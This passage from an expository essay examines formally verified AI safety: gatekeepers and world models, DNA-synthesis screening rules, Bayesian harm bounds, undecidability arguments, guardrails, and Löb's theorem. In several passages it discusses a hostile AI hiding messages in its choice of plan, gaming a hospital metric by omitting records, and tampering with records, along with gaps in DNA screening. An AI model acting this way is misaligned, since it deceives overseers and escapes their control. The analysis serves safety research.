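He argues that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro, commenting below Ammann's reply, agrees that proofs about the weights are unlikely to be practical for transformers. The gatekeeper is meant to avoid this problem by checking the system's output instead of its weights.

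Hatfield-Dodds's more important objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is useful in the lane-keeping example, where a monitor can detect that the wind is too strong only because someone wrote down a limit of 0.1. However, the arithmetic above supports Hatfield-Dodds wherever m is much larger than p, because time is then better spent on the model than on a tighter proof.

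He also doubts that verified software can replace general AI. Explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and a tool that only recommends actions becomes an agent once someone puts it in a loop that carries out its recommendations. Omohundro thinks an AI that accepts formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved. This assumes that people can state their problems formally, which is the second premise. A gatekeeper also does not constrain someone who runs the same AI without one. Omohundro therefore wants the surrounding infrastructure secured too, and worries that models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of harm.

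Hatfield-Dodds complained in a comment on Ammann's reply that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful near-future AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann's account partly supports this complaint. She presents the approach as a way to contain AI that may be unsafe to talk to directly, but excludes natural language from the domains where it works well. She answers that many narrow applications, such as verified software and safer power grids, would together reduce the damage such an AI could do. That is a reasonable case for the research, but it is a weaker claim than a guarantee about the AI.

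### DNA synthesis

Both sides use machines that make DNA as a test case, but the published proposals define the safety requirement in different ways. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a world where AI systems produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that cannot make "certain pathogens", but they later give an example that requires rejecting any sequence that could help produce substances harmful to health.

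Hatfield-Dodds estimates that a proof of safety for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the proof would show that the machine makes only sequences on that list. Such a proof is much more feasible, though the critics' reading fits the original wording better.

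As noted earlier, a rule about a list is easy to state because it refers only to symbols, here strings of the letters A, C, G and T. If L is the list of forbidden sequences, the machine must satisfy

for every order r and every sequence s in L, s does not occur in output(r).

"The machine never makes anything harmful" cannot be stated in a comparable form, because whether a molecule is harmful depends on what it does in a body and what people do with it.

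The easy rule leaves gaps. DNA uses 61 three-letter words for the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, or about three for each. A protein of 100 amino acids therefore has roughly 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible spellings, and listing one does not block the rest. Engineers can fix this by translating each order into amino acids before the comparison, which is still a rule about symbols. But someone could also replace an amino acid with another that leaves the protein's function unchanged, and identifying such replacements requires knowledge of biology. A customer could also order harmless-looking fragments from several machines and join them afterwards, which a proof about one machine would not cover.

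Ammann proposes a rule between these extremes. To show that a virus cannot infect a person, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 human surface proteins, that means 30,000 small simulations instead of one simulation of a whole body. She acknowledges that this is still too hard today and that the rule would also block some helpful gene therapies.

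| Rule | What someone has to formalize | Harm it could miss | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on a forbidden list | Comparison of strings | New or altered pathogens | Very little |
| Only sequences on an approved list | Comparison of strings | The board's mistakes | New research, until the board approves it |
| No virus that can enter human cells | How proteins interact | Toxins, crop diseases | Some gene therapies |
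| Nothing harmful | Biology and human behaviour | None | Nothing, but nobody can write it |

Unlike the forbidden list, the approved list protects against pathogens nobody has thought of yet. However, a board has to judge every new sequence, and the proof does not make those judgements more reliable.

Dickson raises a further difficulty that applies to every row. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design does not show that the machine in the laboratory matches that design and has no hidden back door or manufacturing fault. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular device, but accepts that people would also need to know that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

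### Bounds that hold across several theories

When a verifier uses a set of models, as in the pedestrian example, the most pessimistic model decides, however implausible it is.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Following the average opinion is dangerous because that member may be in the minority. Following the most worried member is safe but may rule out almost every action. Their method limits this overcaution by following the most worried member among those whose theories remain plausible.

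The method gives each theory a prior probability, updates it to a posterior as data arrive, and ranks the theories by posterior. A theory stays in the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts.

For example, suppose three theories, A, B and C, have equal priors. After some data, A has a posterior of 90%, B of 8% and C of 2%. For a proposed action, A predicts harm with probability 0.1%, B with 30% and C with 90%. The average probability of harm, weighted by posterior, is 4.3%.

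| α | Plausible theories | Bound on harm | Confidence that the true theory is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.1% | 70% |
| 0.05 | A, B | 30% | 85% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | 90% | 97% |

The last column follows from a theorem that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With three equal priors, α = 0.01 satisfies this condition for any δ above 3%.

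The proof resembles the one for the robot near the ledge. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the expected value of W never rises as data arrive, so the probability that W ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If W never grows that much, the posterior of the true theory stays above δ times its prior, and so above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory then always meets the condition for staying in the set.

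The guarantee becomes harder to use as the number of theories grows. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, so a theory that the data have almost ruled out can still block an action. The guarantee also requires that the true theory be on the list. Bengio and colleagues note that if it is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it overall. Such a theory might predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

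The method was tested in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, each game lasted up to 25 steps, and each safety rule was run for 10,000 games. With α near 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. At values in between, the rule performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment confirms that caution reduces reward, but it does not show that the method beats simpler ones in practice.

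It also shows why limiting the risk of each action is not enough. Even a rule that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% probability of harm. With a 10% risk at each step, the probability of at least one explosion over 25 steps is about 93%.

### Checking the model while the system runs

The gatekeeper's monitor can reduce m by detecting some errors in the model before they cause harm. If it caught 90% of the errors in time, the 1% bound above would fall to about 0.1%.

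Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that also makes the proof easier. It too keeps a simpler controller in reserve, but nobody has to prove that the advanced controller running the system is safe in the long run. A check at each step only has to confirm that the simpler controller could still bring the system to safety a short time later. The car from the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop and, at ten decisions a second, travels 2 metres between decisions. If the check looks two decisions ahead, the simpler controller has to take over once the clear road ahead falls below 29 metres, assuming a constant speed and a stationary obstacle.

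The rescue still depends on a model of the brakes and the road. The design also works only in situations that remain recoverable. For example, stopping a DNA machine after it has shipped a dangerous sequence does not bring the sequence back.

Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but a conditional guarantee still requires checking that its conditions hold, and monitoring can do part of that.

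### Writing down what matters

Even with a perfect world model, people must still decide which outcomes the system should avoid. They often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, an AI that has to keep a hospital's recorded complications low can do so by leaving some complications out of the records.

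Learning the specification from data does not remove this problem. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which the data indicate harm that has occurred and another in which they indicate harm that someone has recorded. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the two. A small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the system could avoid even a first act of tampering. This protection requires somebody to have included such a theory from the start.

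A specification can also be deliberately too strict. Ammann recommends listing the states a system must not enter instead of trying to formalize everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues add that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" has a fairly clear meaning in a model of positions and speeds.

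A hostile AI could also use its choice among acceptable plans to send a hidden message. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, the choice can carry up to 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. Few practical tasks have just one acceptable solution, so she also proposes a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

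### When AI writes the specification

Developers increasingly ask AI to write code from a short description, and AI can write the formal specification too. A correct proof may then establish something nobody asked for. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

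- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- The result contains no duplicates.

Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, since an empty list has no elements to violate them. A verifier would correctly accept a proof that this useless program meets the specification. The first condition should have required an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

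Lahiri describes an automatic test that finds this mistake before anyone writes the program. It takes examples with known answers, changes the answers to wrong ones, and measures how many of those the specification rejects. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. GPT-4's specification rejects [2, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 3] but accepts [2] and the empty list. The corrected version rejects all four. The result depends on the choice of examples and errors, and the test misses a mistake nobody thought to include.

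Because only the user knows what they meant, a system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that produce different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a 2024 study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. However, if every candidate is based on the same misreading of the request, their outputs don't differ and the system has nothing to ask about.

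The more recent results that Lahiri surveys mostly measure how often AI can complete a proof, not how often the proved statement is what a user wanted. A 2025 system for the programming language Rust used tests of specification quality to select its training data and reached 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o without such training. VeriStruct (2026) verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data. 3DGen (2025) comes closer to addressing whether a specification is what the user wanted. It translated written descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications, improved the specifications with generated tests, and produced verified code from them. Network formats are a favourable case, because engineers have already described them in detail and can test a specification on sample messages.

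Lahiri lists side effects, concurrency and changes to existing code as unsolved problems. Physical safety is even harder, because a programmer can judge at a glance whether [2, 2] is the right answer, but nobody can reliably do the same for an unfamiliar DNA sequence.

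## The claim that AI safety cannot be verified

The critics in the previous section doubt that people can write good enough world models and specifications. A more radical objection is that verification is mathematically impossible even with perfect models and specifications. It rests on a theorem about programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its code, such as having fewer than 100 lines. "Outputs 7 for some input" is a property of what a program computes, because two programs that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

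The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program M ever stops on an input w. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides this correctly for every M and w. If one did, we could write a program G that takes any program p, uses the algorithm to find out whether p stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, G would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

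Take a property P of the kind Rice's theorem covers, and consider a program that runs forever on every input and never outputs anything. Suppose this program lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Choose a program Q that has P. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if M stops, does whatever Q does. If M stops on w, the new program computes the same thing as Q and so has P. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks P. An algorithm that decided P would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

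### From the theorem to AI safety

The argument against verification applies Rice's theorem. Safety depends on what an AI system does, and some programs are safe while others are not, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students use the theorem to assess claims about verified "aligned" AI.

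The last step of the argument, from "no algorithm can decide this for every program" to "nobody can verify an AI system", does not follow. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers also need a proof only about the program they plan to run. For any single program, either an algorithm that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is proving which one does.

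*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, makes the more careful claim that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, be complete and always finish. One of its examples is the property "This agent stays within its refund limit". A verifier may fail to prove this if the agent's code can issue refunds from fifty places. But if the developers route every refund through one function that refuses any payment above the limit, a short proof about that function covers the whole agent, however complicated the rest of it is.

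Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as a subroutine, so proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This is less convincing for today's AI agents, many of which write and run their own code. A better answer is that a system can run arbitrary programs and still have provable properties. The seL4 kernel, for example, runs programs its developers have never seen, and its proofs hold whatever those programs do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's results that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. Even if some questions about such a system are undecidable, a safety requirement need not depend on any of them.

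### What a gatekeeper can clear

A gatekeeper that receives programs from an untrusted AI is closer to the situation in Rice's theorem, because it can't choose which programs arrive. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this case with the rule "never open the safe". The gatekeeper can easily confirm a violation by running the program and recording the step at which the safe opens. But no sound method of checking evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule.

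A self-referential program shows why. The program, which is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's rules, contains a copy of them, searches for evidence that would persuade the gatekeeper to clear it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the gatekeeper would clear a program that opens the safe. A sound gatekeeper never does this, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper can never clear it.

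This does the gatekeeper very little harm, because nobody needs to run that program. A sound verifier can answer "unknown" and refuse permission, so a hostile AI that submits such programs only gets them rejected. The problem is that the gatekeeper may also have to refuse useful, safe programs. Pérez-Acle therefore proposes that the gatekeeper use a checkable set that includes every program it is obliged to admit and no forbidden one, instead of trying to classify every program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are not a sample of the software people want to run, so we cannot infer from this how many useful programs a real gatekeeper would reject.

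### A program that PA cannot prove safe

Undecidability also limits what any one formal system can prove. Suppose a sound system T could prove the safety of every safe program. We could then decide whether a program is safe by running it while searching through all T-proofs. An unsafe program would eventually do harm, and for a safe one we would eventually find a proof. Since no procedure can decide safety for every program, there must be some safe program that T cannot prove safe.

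The earlier program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 is an example for Peano Arithmetic (PA). If it does harm only when it finds such a proof in PA, it is safe if and only if PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the program safe.

Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove the safety of a program that searches for contradictions in PA and acts unsafely only if it finds one, but a stronger system can. Standard set theory proves that PA is consistent, so anyone who trusts set theory can accept the program. Set theory cannot prove the safety of a similar program that searches for contradictions in set theory. Incompleteness therefore always concerns whether a particular system can prove a statement, and it does not make any program's safety unprovable in every system.

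Pérez-Acle gives a similar example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has been unsolved since the eighteenth century, and nobody knows whether it can be proved.

The contradiction-searcher is hard to verify because its behaviour depends on whether an unlimited search ever succeeds. Ordinary control systems don't depend on such a search. The lane-keeping vehicle also runs without end, but it repeats the same small calculation at every step, so a few lines of arithmetic cover all the steps. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a research note, adds that incompleteness applies to a learned system only insofar as it operates as a theorem prover. A language model is not a set of axioms, and it has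 no formally defined consistency.

A system could take this form if it acted on the results of its own proof search. For example, a controller might open a valve whenever it finds a PA-proof that opening it is safe. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that every valve is safe to open, including dangerous ones. Showing that the controller never opens a dangerous valve therefore requires a reason to believe what PA proves about valves, which PA may be unable to provide.

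### Systems that always halt

A network with a fixed input size allows only finitely many inputs, so in principle a verifier can check them all. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that an input of L bits requires 2ᴸ checks. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. At 32 bits each, that makes 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations, which would take about 5 × 10²² years to check at 10¹⁸ per second. Yet verifiers settle the standard ACAS Xu claims within two minutes each, because they avoid this exhaustive search by using the network's structure to check whole regions of inputs at once.

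Some worst cases still require a lot of computation with any method. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must take nearly T steps on some program. Otherwise a program could run the checker on itself and then, still within T steps, do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt, and claim that this makes their alignment decidable. For an AI agent, which calls a language model repeatedly in a loop, they suggest a counter that forces it to stop. A guarantee of halting does make alignment decidable if the size of the inputs and the number of steps also have fixed limits, but it is not enough by itself. For example, a program could take a number n, run M for n steps, and open the safe if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if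 M never stops, so deciding its safety for every M would again solve the halting problem. Halting is not necessary either, as the lane-keeping proof shows.

Melo and colleagues also propose a kind of shield that requires less computation than checking every input. A judge function replaces any output it rejects with one it is known to approve. If the judge always finishes, the combined system satisfies the judge by construction. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned. Their more general conclusion, that one can build provably aligned systems although no method can assess all systems, is correct for any alignment property that can be formalized.

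### Four different obstacles

Arguments about unverifiability often run together four obstacles that call for different responses.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No algorithm gives a correct answer for every program in an unlimited class | Restrict the class, or let the verifier answer "unknown" |
| Incompleteness | A particular formal system cannot prove a particular true statement | Use a stronger system that people have reason to trust |
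| Computational cost | A method would give the answer, but takes too long | Use the system's structure, simplify the system, or prove a weaker claim |
| Missing specification | Nobody has stated formally what the system must do | Define the requirement, or choose a narrower one |

A faster computer helps only when verification takes too long. Without a specification, even a very small program cannot be verified, because there is nothing yet to decide or prove. The missing specification is the first obstacle to verifying a claim such as "this chatbot never helps anyone commit a crime", and Rice's theorem is irrelevant until someone has written that specification.

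### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a system cannot be both truly general and permanently certifiable as safe. The first part of the paper covers fixed systems, using results by Rice and Gödel for unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's theorem for finite systems. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The paper concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all systems and specifications.

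That conclusion is reasonable, but much weaker than the title suggests. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can certify any fixed finite structure, although the search may take too much computation to be practical. In reply to Melo and colleagues, the paper argues that this does not help with a system that changes itself, because the guarantee would have to cover whatever configuration comes next. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out proving a particular statement about infinitely many configurations. Lamport's proof about the buffer, for example, holds for a buffer of any size.

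The second part of the paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Its main theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether one modification preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. One condition is that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe. This excludes pure safety properties such as "never open the safe", which an inactive program satisfies. The exclusion is a minor weakness, because Rice's theorem gives the same result for those properties whenever the rule preserves the status of some programs and changes that of others.

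Gumbau Mezquita then infers that safety can be certified to persist only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. A small example refutes this. Call a program safe if it returns an output for every input. Let each new version begin by running the old version on the input 0. If the old version returns 0, the new one never returns anything. If the old version returns any other number, the new one returns that number plus 1 for every input. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. Suppose the first program always returns 1. Its successors always return 2, 3, 4, and so on. The system never stops changing, and we can prove in one line that every version is safe. The theorem rules out a general test for all programs, but there may still be a proof that covers a particular system's whole future.

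The paper draws a similarly unsupported conclusion about verifiers. It proves that for every "bounded verification scheme" that accepts correct evidence, some system behaves well on the inputs checked and badly elsewhere, yet passes. By definition, such a scheme checks only the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, never its code, so the result is about testing. The proof that the tripling program never outputs 7 covers infinitely many inputs because it uses the code. The claim that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI relies on the same restriction, but a short proof checker can reject invalid proofs from a far more capable system.

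The practical part of the paper is more moderate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the main theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, and that an AI could attach a proof of safety to its actions. Both are real restrictions on the system, and the paper gives a good reason to impose them by showing that no universal test can determine whether unrestricted self-modification is safe.

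### Guardrails and Gödel

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related claim about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI from answering harmful prompts. In announcing the work, which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, NIST said that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, derives this from Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

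The proof concerns prompts that the policy already blocks. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a large number. Only finitely many algorithms have n bits or fewer, and there are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true for some x. A program could search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some x, and then output that x. The program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it ever found such a proof, its own output of x would make the proven statement false. So a sound checker never accepts a proof of the statement, even where it is true.

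This is a valid argument about how far a prompt can be compressed, but it covers only prompts that the guardrails block, so it does not show that any prompt gets past them. For example, a guardrail could allow only 1,000 vetted questions and block everything else. It would block infinitely many prompts, so the theorem would apply, but no harmful prompt would get through. A guardrail this strict would make a poor chatbot, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every finite set of guardrails has a hole.

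Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In the case where short algorithms can output every blocked prompt, Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the statement is false in that case, so the checker has not missed a true statement. The paper is right that nobody could test every prompt that fits into a modern system, but the obstacle there is the amount of computation required.

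The practical advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible because attackers regularly get past the guardrails of language models. Vassilev gives a better explanation for these failures elsewhere in the paper, with the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". It could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and no one can tell which from the words alone. Before anyone can prove that a filter handles such requests correctly, someone has to define the correct response.

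## Provability predicates and Löb's theorem

Several arguments in the last section relied on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is a special case of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem determines when a formal system T can prove □φ → φ, the claim that φ is true if a T-proof of φ exists. Its proof takes about a dozen lines and needs only a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves and three facts about the provability predicate □.

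### The derivability conditions

Logicians call the three facts the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ.

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that if an implication and its first part are both provable, then so is its second part.
- Provability of provability: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then "φ is provable" is provable too.

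Necessitation holds because T can check any actual proof by calculation. Distribution holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding one line, by modus ponens, gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works.

Necessitation applies only to sentences that T has proved without extra assumptions. It does not provide the implication φ → □φ, which T often cannot prove. For example, the earlier program outputs 7 only if it finds a T-proof of 0 = 1. Let φ be the sentence "this program never outputs 7". If T is sound, φ is true but T does not prove it, so □φ is false. The implication φ → □φ is then false, so a sound T cannot prove it. A proof therefore cannot assume φ and then use necessitation to infer □φ.

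T proves φ → □φ when φ states that a search succeeds after finitely many steps, as in "this program outputs 7 at some point". If the program does output 7, the record of its run up to that point gives a proof that it does, and T can prove this in general. The sentence □φ is also of this kind, because it states that a search for a proof of φ succeeds, so T proves □φ → □□φ (provability of provability).

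### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma states that for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that

T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. In other words, T proves that ψ is true exactly when its own code number has the property F.

The sentence ψ contains a calculation that produces its own code number, rather than the number written out. Let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by substituting the number n for the variable in the formula with code n. A machine can calculate s, so T can express it. Let b be the code of the formula F(s(x)), and let ψ be F(s(b)). By definition, s(b) is the code of the sentence we get by putting b into F(s(x)), and that sentence is ψ. T can verify this calculation, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝).

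If F(x) is "no T-proof of the sentence with code x exists", the lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The other half, that T does not refute G, holds if T is sound.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. To prove it, we apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ". This gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

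| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | Provability of provability |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | The theorem's assumption |
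| 10 | □ψ → φ | Lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | Line 10 and the other direction of line 1 |
| 12 | □ψ | Necessitation, line 11 |
| 13 | φ | Lines 10 and 12 |

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then pigs can fly" to prove that pigs can fly. The paradox works for any conclusion because φ always follows from "φ is true". For provability, the corresponding step is line 9, and the argument works only for those φ for which T can prove that line.

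Löb's paper answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, which rules out the possibility that H is false and unprovable.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves a contradiction.

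Gödel only outlined a proof of this theorem, and Hilbert and Bernays later published a full one. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) states it for systems that include IΣ₁, a weaker version of PA that allows induction only for certain simple formulas, so the result doesn't depend on the full strength of PA.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Adding ¬φ to T as an axiom gives a new system that proves ¬□φ, which states that T does not prove φ. T does not prove φ exactly when the new system is consistent, so the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

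### Why the result is surprising

Anyone who trusts T accepts □φ → φ for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only when it already proves φ, so the implication adds nothing. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If T could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", T would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

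A sound T does not prove the negation, □φ ∧ ¬φ, either, because no sentence provable in T is false. It therefore leaves □φ → φ undecided for every φ it cannot prove.

The limit applies only to statements about all possible proofs at once. For any particular number n, T proves "if n codes a T-proof of φ, then φ". If n codes such a proof, T proves φ, and the implication follows. If it does not, T proves this by calculation, and the implication holds because its first part is false. T generally cannot prove the single statement that covers every n. A system that reasons in T can therefore use any proof it has already found, but it cannot show in advance that every proof it might accept will have a true conclusion. This causes difficulty when the system has to rely on a successor that also acts on T-proofs.

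### The logic GL

The derivability conditions hold whatever φ is about, so we can study how provability behaves without looking inside the sentences. The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, does this with formulas built from letters such as p and q, the usual logical connectives, and □. Its axioms are:

- every formula that is true by propositional logic alone
- distribution, □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
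- Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p.

Its rules are necessitation and modus ponens, which derives q from p and p → q. Together with the axioms, these rules imply □p → □□p, which says that if p is provable, then it is provable that p is provable. Gödel had earlier compared provability to the □ of another modal logic, S4. But S4 also includes □p → p for every p, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system can prove this about its own standard provability predicate.

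Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a modal formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every arithmetic translation of it. A translation replaces the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic and reads □ as "PA proves". GL therefore contains every general law about provability in PA that PA can prove and this modal language can express.

A program can also decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL by checking finite trees. In these trees, □p is true at a point if p is true at every point further up. No points lie above the tip of a branch, so □p is true there even when p is false, in which case □p → p fails. This formula is therefore not a theorem of GL, and by Solovay's theorem there is a sentence p for which PA does not prove it. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ is true at every point of every tree, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. GL does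 not help with individual sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it only describes patterns that hold for all sentences.

### Machine-checked proofs

The 13-line proof of Löb's theorem is short because it assumes the derivability conditions. Proving that an actual provability predicate satisfies them, especially the third, takes much more work, and textbooks often only sketch it. Saitou and Noguchi carried out the full proof in the proof assistant Lean. They completed both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025, and published a full account in 2026. They used no AI-written code in these three proofs.

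Natarajan Shankar began the work of machine-checking Gödel's theorems in 1986. Some later machine-checked proofs assumed part of what the second theorem needs or used finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi believe that theirs is the first complete version done entirely within arithmetic, and that nobody had machine-checked Solovay's theorem before.

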